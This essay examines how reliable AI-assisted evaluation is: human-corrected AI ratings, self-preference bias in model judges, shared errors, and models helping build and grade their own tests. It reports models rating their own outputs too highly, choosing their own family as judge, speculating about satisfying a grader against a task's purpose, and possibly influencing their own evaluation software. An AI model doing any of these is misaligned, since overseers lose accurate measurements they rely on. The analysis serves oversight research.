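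Mistakes that people share with the AI rater are harder to correct, because the method treats the human ratings as correct. Suppose 10% of answers contain a subtle error that both miss. Their ratings of those answers agree, so the correction does nothing, and the estimate stays at 72% when only 62% of the answers are acceptable. Shared mistakes also raise the correlation between human and AI ratings, which narrows the margin of error.

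People should therefore rate the sample without seeing the AI rater's verdicts. Otherwise, over-reliance would turn the AI rater's errors into gold labels.

Some gold labels come from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. All the judges came from one model family. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between models, and a correction based on such labels could miss errors the models share.

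### How many human ratings to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the variance formula to plan an evaluation in advance. Let *m* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without an AI rater, and *T* the total number of outputs that the AI rater grades, including those that people also rate. The number of human ratings needed is then

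*T* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (*T*/*m* − *ρ*²)

The table shows the results for a target equivalent to 200 human ratings.

| Correlation | Human ratings needed with 2,000 AI ratings | With unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.84 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 20 |

The row for a correlation of 0.84 is Kim's example, which the paper gives as a squared correlation of 0.70. Collecting AI ratings beyond the first 2,000 barely reduces the number of human ratings needed. Using a better AI rater reduces it much more, although even a mediocre one helps somewhat.

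In practice, the correlation between AI and human ratings can be low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 picked the same winner as people in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If wins were evenly split, the correlation would be about 0.37, and adding AI ratings to 200 human votes would give an estimate about as precise as one from 230 human votes alone. A stronger AI rater might not do much better because the human votes are noisy, as the experts' disagreements with users in *Search Arena* suggest.

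The developer has to estimate the correlation from a pilot. If the true correlation is 0.7, a pilot with 50 outputs could easily give anything from about 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings, measures a squared correlation of 0.70, and so collects 65 human ratings. If the true squared correlation is 0.50, the result will be only as precise as 126 human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low correlation or checking a range of values. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* derives a bound for a related problem, how many human ratings it takes to measure an AI rater's agreement with people.

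It also makes sense to collect more human ratings where the AI rater is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the AI rater grades two kinds of output, 500 of each, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The best plan uses 33 human ratings for the first kind and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. A plan that concentrates on the wrong kind needs 195. But by the same formula, sampling both kinds equally would take only about 101, so a developer that doesn't know where its AI rater is weak loses little by doing that.

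### AI raters compared with experts and non-experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026) compared AI raters with experts at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. The AI raters used the experts' rubrics to score written answers and records of AI agents' work. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's grades were from the expert grade on average, as a percentage of the scale. It also shows this figure for non-experts on the two tasks where RAND tested them.

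| Material graded | GPT-4.1 | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | not tested |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | not tested |

These results come from the simplest method, in which the model receives the whole rubric in one prompt. More elaborate methods rarely helped, and some made the error much larger. When a model first rewrote the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error on responses to harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Grading one rubric item at a time did help some weaker models with the biology answers.

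The comparison with non-experts is much less certain. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. Without the adjustment, the biology gap was 5.3 points and significant. With only three graders per task, the results depend heavily on who the graders were. RAND also did not bar them from using AI tools, so they may have graded some answers with AI help.

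Grading the biology answers cost about $0.16 with GPT-4.1 and $240 with each non-expert. Dev and colleagues recommend using AI raters to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. That is reasonable for the many cheap ratings, but experts still need to grade the random sample used for the correction. An average error of 12% doesn't show whether the AI rater is too generous or too harsh, or how strongly its grades correlate with the experts'.

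### The limit when no judge is stronger

Dorner and colleagues prove that an AI rater no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human ratings needed. Better AI raters therefore can't make human ratings almost unnecessary if the models they judge improve just as fast.

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right. An AI rater with the same accuracy misjudges five of the answers, as many as the model got wrong. The rater can agree with the gold labels 95% of the time and still be a poor guide to how many answers are wrong. A rater that accepted every answer would have the same agreement, but its ratings would have zero correlation with the gold labels.

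The theorem applies to right-or-wrong ratings. Let *b* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, and assume that the AI rater's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than *b*. One version of the proof has four steps:

1. Replace each AI verdict with *r*, the actual chance that an output with that verdict is right. For example, *r* might be 0.97 for accepted outputs and 0.60 for rejected ones.
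2. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the verdict is *r*(1 − *r*). Call its average *U*. Without the verdict, the uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). The squared correlation is the share that the verdict removes, so *ρ*² = 1 − *U*/(*b*(1 − *b*)).
3. Someone who guessed "right" with probability *r* would be wrong 2*U* of the time. Algebra shows that, under the assumption about accuracy, this error rate can't be lower than the model's own, 1 − *b*. So *U* is at least (1 − *b*)/2.
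4. Substituting this into step 2 gives *ρ*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*). The value of each human rating therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) ≤ 2*b*, which is never more than 2.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 1.8. Measuring its score to within ±1.5 points takes about 1,540 human ratings without an AI rater and at least 850 with one. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted estimate, assuming that people rate a uniformly random sample and that the method doesn't use the content of the prompts.

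This is especially a problem for a developer with a new leading model. The available judges are the new model, its predecessors and competitors' models. If judging an answer is about as hard as giving one, none of them is likely to be more accurate than the new model. Kim's example of 65 human ratings requires a squared correlation of 0.70, but the limit allows at most 0.50, which raises the number of human ratings to 106. The same limit applies when many cheap ratings come from people who know less than the model and only a few come from experts.

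The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. In the best case, each human rating counts for four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, and for 20 if it makes a tenth as many. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, each rating usually counted for less than two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. With right-or-wrong verdicts on the exam questions, each rating counted for more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little.

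The most promising way round the limit is to find tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as writing code that a judge can run. The judge can then be more accurate than the model even if it couldn't have done the work itself. A developer with plenty of expert labels can also train a specialised judge. Dividing the questions by subject didn't help much, since the factor for each subject still rarely exceeded two.

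AI ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed by much less when the judge shares the model's mistakes. Suppose both answer two-choice questions, and the judge gets every question wrong that the model does, plus some others. The judge then accepts all of the model's wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, adding AI ratings makes each human rating count as at most 1.125 human ratings, so 200 are equivalent to no more than 225. The correction can still remove self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own family's outputs, from the average score, but almost all the information must come from the human ratings.

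## When the helper and the judged model are related

Human ratings can remove an AI rater's favouritism from an average score, but they don't change its individual verdicts or the critiques and quotations that a model gives to people. The helper is often related to the model under test. For example, CriticGPT reviewed code by ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant was a Gemini model that checked Gemini's answers. Such a helper may show self-preference bias, rating an output too highly because it resembles the helper's own work. It may also overlook a flaw because it would have made the same mistake, which isn't favouritism but can produce ratings that look the same.

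### Telling bias from a correct judgment

Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. The last part matters, because a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's may simply be right. For comparisons of two answers, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from this definition:

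bias = share of comparisons where the model picks its own answer − share where its own answer is better

The second share comes from gold labels. A model can pick its own answer when that answer is worse and reject it when it is better, and these two mistakes cancel out in the formula. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the model's own answer is worse.

Even with gold labels, poor judgment can look like bias. On questions a model finds hard, its own answer is usually the worse one, and it may judge badly no matter who wrote the answers. Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the model's own answer with another model's answer that loses to the same rival. A biased model will pick its own losing answers more often than other models' losing answers.

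The table shows three invented AI raters that each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions.

| | Fair rater with good answers | Poor rater | Biased rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Own answer is better, by gold labels | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 0 of 30 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Picks another model's equally bad answer | 0 of 30 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

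All three raters have a raw win rate of 70%. Measured against the gold labels, the fair rater shows no bias and the other two show the same bias of 20 points. Those two differ only in the last row, where the biased rater picks its own bad answers 40% of the time and other models' bad answers 10% of the time, while the poor rater picks both equally often.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, using the methods of four earlier studies. On average, the test accounted for about 90% of what those methods would have counted as self-preference, and half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

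Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On a set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 was instead about 20 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. These models are old now, and the gold labels for open-ended tasks such as summaries came from other models.

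### Bias without names

More recent models still rate their own work highly when they aren't told who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. To measure bias, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

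All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raw win rates would have given a different picture. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 30% of the time, but still ranked it 0.73 places higher than the other models did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors' answers, and the other models mostly agreed that its answers were the best.

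These figures measure disagreement between models, because doctors had not finished rating the answers. If Claude Opus 5 were the best judge as well as the best author, it would be right to rank its own answers higher than the other models did. Better judgment can't explain why the weakest models also ranked their own answers too high, but a blind spot could. A model that mistakes a wrong treatment for the right one will recommend it, then approve the recommendation when judging the answer.

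Clear criteria don't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about outputs, such as whether a program passes a given test. A computer could check the correct answers. For each model, they calculated

rate of passing its own failures / rate of passing unrelated models' failures

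A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, most models had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it judged other models' code very well. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so it can't have passed many of their failures. Its own failures may also have been subtler. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 models judged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest group.

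This rules out that GPT-5's mistakes were hard for every model to spot. They may still have been hard for GPT-5 in particular, since the misunderstanding that produced a bug could also lead the model to approve it. The comparison by Roytburg and colleagues addresses this better, because their results were similar when they used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake.

Pombal and colleagues also looked at HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. GPT-5 favored itself over other models by more than 4 points out of 100, which could change the order of leading models. The small model Gemma 3 4B favored itself by almost 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so these figures also depend on how models judge one another.

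### Whether better models are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model judged each pair once in each order. The researchers measured a model's bias as the rate at which it picked its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it picked a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

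Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most strongly (31 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly (23 points). The models that were best at telling good answers from bad ones were no fairer. Of these 13 models, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

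Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general preferences for a style. It corrects for how consistently a model chooses but doesn't fully remove those preferences, so a model that writes long answers and prefers long answers from anyone would still appear to favour itself. "Equal quality" is also approximate, since the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. The results are good evidence that a capable model isn't automatically neutral, but weaker evidence of exactly how biased any particular model is.

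### Bias from a label

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models gave a transcript a higher score when told that Claude had written it. According to *Section 4b* (2026), an outside summary of that part of the system card, the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

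This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the medical study. A label test compares reactions to a name, so it can't detect a preference for Claude's style or a failure to notice Claude's typical mistakes. A model could ignore the label and still rate Claude's work too highly.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each model, and excluded two models that gave almost everything similar scores. But when the researchers labeled a selection "your own" instead of "another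 language model's", its score rose by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

In the medical study, revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may not know that "gpt-5.6-sol" refers to itself, but it can understand "your own" without knowing its name. Labels may also matter more for story ideas, which have no correct answer. For research proposals, Chae and colleagues found that the "own" label raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores.

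The tests therefore respond to different things:

| Test | Own style can affect it | A label can affect it | Blind spots could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly |
| Ansari and colleagues, names hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pombal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly |
| Anthropic's test, from *Section 4b* | No | Yes | No |
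| Chae and colleagues, with labels | No | Yes | No |

### When a model chooses the judge

A model can also favour its own model family before any rating. *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In the first, the agents graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither gave meaningfully better grades to code labelled as its own company's.

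In the second, the agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time and Codex almost always used OpenAI's. In the third, they designed evaluation systems for areas such as clinical trials and AI safety reviews. Both almost always chose their own model as the judge when they could name any model.

Much of Claude's preference came from the product around the model. When the instructions recommended a competitor, Opus 4.6 still chose itself as judge 92% of the time inside Claude Code, but only 7% of the time without Claude Code's built-in instructions and tools. When choosing software, the model mentioned a built-in guide to Anthropic's programming interface in its reasoning. It is less clear why it chose itself as judge.

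A model that grades fairly can therefore still give biased advice. If an engineer asks a coding agent to set up an evaluation and doesn't specify the judge, the agent may choose a model related to the one being tested, even though no one decided that it should.

### Shared errors

Different models often make the same mistakes, as in the correlated puzzle failures mentioned earlier. How often two models agree isn't enough to measure this, because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

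*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the models would agree if they had the same accuracy but made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-choice questions right. Both would be right on 64% of questions, and they would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. Their similarity is zero if they actually agree on 65.3% of questions, and 0.42 if they agree on 80%. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures similarities that don't show in the final answers.

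Goel and colleagues found that AI raters gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as capability increased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats favouring functionally similar models as an extension of self-preference, but shared mistakes are enough to produce this effect, because an AI rater that makes the same factual mistake as the judged model will mark the false statement as true.

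A related model's approval may be only weak evidence that an answer is right, as another invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and two checkers each accept 95% of the right ones. An independent checker also accepts 2 of the wrong answers, so 2.3% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A related checker accepts 7 of the wrong answers, which raises that share to 7.6%, not much better than the 10% before any check. The related checker agrees with the judged model more often, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

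### Relationships through training data

Models from different companies can also be related. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and the new model may pick up that model's style and habits. If the model that wrote the training text, or a related model, later rates the new model's outputs, its scores may be too high. Researchers call this preference leakage.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three ways the model that wrote the training text can be related to the AI rater. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. Most developers don't disclose where their training text came from, so outsiders can't easily check. A company that chooses a competitor's model as an independent judge may not know whether the two are related.

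Training a model on another model's text can spread errors as well as style. If the older model wrongly explains how a drug works, the newer one may learn the mistake, and the older one will then approve it. A test for a preferred style would not detect this.

### How the problem reaches human raters

A related assistant can affect a person's rating in several ways. Its critique may leave out a flaw, so the rater isn't prompted to check for it. If it selects evidence, it may not search for the page that contradicts the output, because it doesn't identify anything in the output as doubtful. If it fills in a score in advance, the rater may adjust that score instead of scoring the output independently.

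A model can even determine which outputs people see. When Anthropic looked for bad behaviour in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it checked the model's internal activity for signs of things like deception. A system based on Claude sorted the suspicious records into groups, and after further filtering, people reviewed the most worrying ones. A sorting mistake could keep people from ever seeing a record.

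Researchers have measured only some of the steps between a related assistant and a wrong human rating.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some models score their own or similar models' outputs too highly | Measured in models |
| A related assistant leaves flaws out of critiques or selects favourable evidence for this reason | Inferred |
| Raters adopt an assistant's mistakes | Measured in people |
| Raters helped by a related assistant make more mistakes than raters helped by an equally good unrelated one | Inferred |

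The evidence for the third step comes mainly from fact-checking experiments by Google DeepMind and by Irons and colleagues. Neither group compared assistants related to the judged model with unrelated ones.

The Google DeepMind figures allow a rough estimate of the fourth step. Suppose an assistant misjudges 5 more outputs in every 100 because it is related to the judged model. With the full display, raters were 86% accurate when the assistant was right and about 45% accurate when it was wrong, so those 5 cases would lead to about 2 more wrong ratings. With only the evidence shown, raters were 79% and 64% accurate, so the same cases would lead to fewer than 1 more wrong rating. The second estimate may be too low, because a blind spot could affect which evidence the assistant chooses as well as its verdict.

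Two additional mistakes per 100 could matter a lot when comparing two models that are only a few points apart, because the mistakes would all favour the same model.

Experiments with CriticGPT and with models that criticised their own summaries showed that a related assistant can still be useful. It is unclear how much more raters would have found with an equally skilled critic unrelated to the judged model.

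### Raters who use chatbots on their own

A developer may think its human ratings are unaided when some raters are asking a chatbot. A rater who is paid per task can paste in two answers, ask which is better and submit the reply. The developer then unknowingly has a rating from an AI model that it didn't choose and that may be related to the one under test.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a paid summarising task. We can't infer from this how many raters use one now, because the estimate is old and people have more reason to use a chatbot for writing than for choosing the better of two answers. But chatbots have become much better and more widely used since then, so a developer shouldn't assume that the number is small.

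Hidden AI use by human raters undermines the statistical correction for an AI rater's errors. In the earlier example, the correction lowered the AI rater's 80% to 72%. If a quarter of the human raters had secretly copied the same AI rater's verdicts, the correction would average 6 points instead of 8, and the estimate would average 74%. The estimate would also look more precise than it was.

### What the remedies can fix

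Hiding the author's name is easy and removes any effect of the label. The medical study suggests that this isn't enough, since almost all of the bias was present without names. A developer could also have a model rewrite all outputs in the same style. This might help, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference. But rewriting can remove or introduce flaws, and it leaves shared errors in place.

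The questions a developer asks the judge also make some difference. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though much of that came from one model, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably help, and Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results from it.

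Using a judge from another developer prevents a model from rating its own work, but the two models may still share training data or make the same mistakes. The outside model may also be a worse judge. For example, in the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was by far the most biased rater of code but also the most accurate. Using another developer's judge also doesn't remove the limit on how many human ratings an AI rater can save when it is no more accurate than the model it judges.

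A panel of models from several developers can outvote one that favours its own responses. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of five models from different families on simple instructions. The vote reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy didn't fall. The quality of the panel's members mattered more than the variety of families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which several leading models grade responses from those same models, found no strong sign of self-preference. Its conclusions about how the models compare stayed much the same when a single model did the grading.

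A panel of models is less effective against errors its members share. Suppose each of five models misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, a majority misses it about 16% of the time. If they all miss it in the same cases, the majority still misses it 30% of the time, and their unanimous vote makes the wrong result more convincing.

People may catch errors that a whole panel of models misses, since in the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with the models' errors. This is a reason to keep a human-only control sample, a random set of outputs that people rate without a critique, a suggested score or a chatbot. A developer can compare these ratings with assisted ratings of the same outputs to see whether the assistant raises scores for models in its own family more than for other models.

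Collecting a control sample of unassisted ratings takes more than telling raters not to use AI. They could work on supervised computers without access to chatbots, for example, and the developer would have to pay them for the additional time. On difficult material, the raters would also need to be experts, because unaided non-experts may miss the same flaws as the models. The assisted and unassisted ratings would then agree, and the developer would overlook those flaws.

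To test whether the relationship itself causes harm, a developer could randomly assign raters either a related assistant or an unrelated one of similar skill, then compare their ratings with expert gold labels. The outputs should contain the models' natural mistakes, because flaws planted by people, though easier to count, may not be the ones that related models miss.

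## When a model helps to build and run its own tests

A model can affect the result of an evaluation even when people give every rating. Developers now use their own models for much of the other work: writing the tasks, building the software that runs them, collecting the outputs and interpreting the scores. Sometimes they use the same model they are testing. A model that deliberately interfered with its tests would be a serious danger, but ordinary mistakes and biases can also make the results wrong.

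### Writing tasks and building the test software

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model repairs broken programs. Each task needs a broken program, an instruction and a set of hidden checks that a correct repair would pass. A model can draft all three, and a person may then check a sample to see whether the tasks make sense and the answers are right. Checking a sample will reveal bad tasks, but not the kinds of bug that the tasks leave out. If the model hasn't learned about some kind of bug, it probably won't write tasks that test for that bug, and its score will be too high if it is also the model being tested.

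People write faulty tasks too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model at release, leaves out the airline part of a customer-service test. Anthropic had reported loopholes in that part, and the test's outside developers had not yet fixed them.

A harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, enforces time limits and records what happens. Changing the harness can change a score as much as changing the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with a standard harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the standard harness, so it led by about 8 points when GPT-5.2-Codex used the same harness and by less than 1 when it used OpenAI's. Anthropic used the higher figure for OpenAI's model in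 its summary table.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a poor harness makes a model look safer than it is. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the usual one.

A model that repairs a test harness can change scores by accident, and even correct repairs can introduce a bias. In an invented example, the tested model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The harness wrongly fails five of those and wrongly passes five that the model didn't solve, so the reported score is still 60. The wrong failures produce error messages, so an engineer asks the model to fix them, and the score rises to 65. Nobody investigates the wrong passes, because nothing looks broken. A reviewer who checked each change would have approved it, because each repair was correct.

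### Running and grading

A model can also start the test runs, watch for crashes and repeat runs that go wrong. Suppose the tested model solves each task half the time. If the model running the tests treats every failure as a crash and repeats the run once, the score rises from 50% to 75%. A person who sees only the final table won't notice. Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench task 15 times, in three batches at different times. This averages out luck, but not a fault that affects all 1,335 runs.

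The choice of settings can also change how a model compares with others. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using outside software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% at the next one down. Its predecessor scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.6%, so Opus 4.6 trailed both at maximum effort but beat both at the next setting down. Anthropic put the lower score in its main table and the higher one in a footnote. A model helping with the tests would have chosen the higher score if told to find the best setting, and a person in a hurry might have done the same.

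A computer can grade a program by running it, but developers often use AI raters for questions about behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one such case from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each test conversation. A judge model then scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape its behaviour. 43% of conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

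cheema finds the reporting of these results confusing, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% would be hard to check in any case. There are no gold labels for whether a model noticed a test, so if the judge was a little too ready to see a connection, nobody could correct it against known answers.

### Analysing the results and writing the report

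A large evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so models also sort and summarise it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a review of several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. The previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised the records and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related records. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

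The researchers' reading is a good check on false alarms but a weak one on cases that Opus 4.7 missed. Suppose the model missed half of the cases, so that the true rate was 0.2% instead of the reported 0.1%. Someone who read 1,000 records at random would expect to find two cases, and would have a 14% chance of finding none. If the reported rate was right, they would expect to find one, so it would be very hard to tell the two rates apart.

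The results then go into a report, and small errors slip in whoever writes it. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the wrong model name in charts and the wrong effort setting in a sentence. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it had attributed a quotation to the wrong model.

Anthropic made a more important correction to its risk report on Mythos Preview, a written argument about how dangerous that model was. It changed a passage to make clear that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic's lists of corrections don't show whether people or models made these errors. A model that drafts from notes could easily make the same kind of error, and a person who reads only the draft would have no reason to doubt it.

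The last step is deciding what the scores mean. Opus 4.6 did so well on short research tasks that its scores could no longer show that it was unable to do an entry-level researcher's job, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such decisions still come down to "vibes", though most of them turn out well. On biological risks, Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to state what result would have changed its decision. That would also make faulty tests easier to deal with, because without a stated threshold nobody can tell whether a 5-point error caused by the test software mattered.

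### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure about Opus 4.6 involves several of these steps. The company wrote that its evaluation process increasingly relied on its own models. It had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that this could let a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, influence the software designed to measure it.

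Anthropic thought that the risk was not significant because models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on models for tasks that affect whether an evaluation can be trusted. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing remedies. In the disclosure, Anthropic didn't specify which tests the model had worked on, or whether anyone repeated them without its help. OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex in much the same way around that time.

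Both of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's goals, but even a model with good goals can still misread an error message or change the wrong line. Neither reason makes that less likely. The main protection against such mistakes is a person who reads the change and understands it, which is harder under time pressure. An engineer who could go through a repair line by line in a week may only check that the tests run again if given an hour.

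This problem has probably grown since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic doesn't say that any of this was test software, but if people couldn't have written the code in the time available, they will also struggle to check it.

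### The circularity objection

Anthropic's second reason invites the objection that its reassurance is circular. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic considers the model's help safe partly because it found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.
2. Some of the tests behind that finding used software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair, or results that it had helped to analyse.
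3. A mistake in the repairs or the analysis could hide the evidence that those tests were meant to find.
4. Therefore, a clean result from those tests can't by itself show that the model's help was safe.

Anthropic stated the first premise itself, and the third is true of almost any software. The second is likely, but Anthropic didn't say that the repaired software included its tests for dangerous goals. If the model worked only on something like programming benchmarks, the objection would mostly fail.

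Even if all three premises are true, a clean result can still be some evidence against a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that sound tests would detect it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2%. If mistakes in the software cut the detection rate to 40%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. The chance would stay at 10% only if the tests could not detect the flaw at all.

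Anthropic's first reason may not avoid the circle, even though it concerns the company's training practices in general. Anthropic's confidence in those practices presumably comes in part from tests of earlier models, and Claude models may have helped with those tests too. In September 2026, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This makes the first reason less reassuring for the models that followed Opus 4.6, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6 itself.

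### Evidence that bypasses the developer's tests

The best reply to the objection is evidence that never passed through Anthropic's software. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Opus 4.6 on private puzzles, Artificial Analysis compared its professional work with other models', and Vals AI tested it on financial research. Opus 4.6 outperformed its rivals in all three. These results are good evidence that Anthropic's own tests did not greatly exaggerate the model's abilities, but they show almost nothing about its goals.

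There was less outside evidence about Opus 4.6's behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute and two private organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, ran their own tests, but outside testers had only days. Apollo also warned that the model's awareness of being tested made it hard to tell whether it was well behaved. Reports from people who used the model in their ordinary work also do not depend on the test software, but rare problems may not appear in them.

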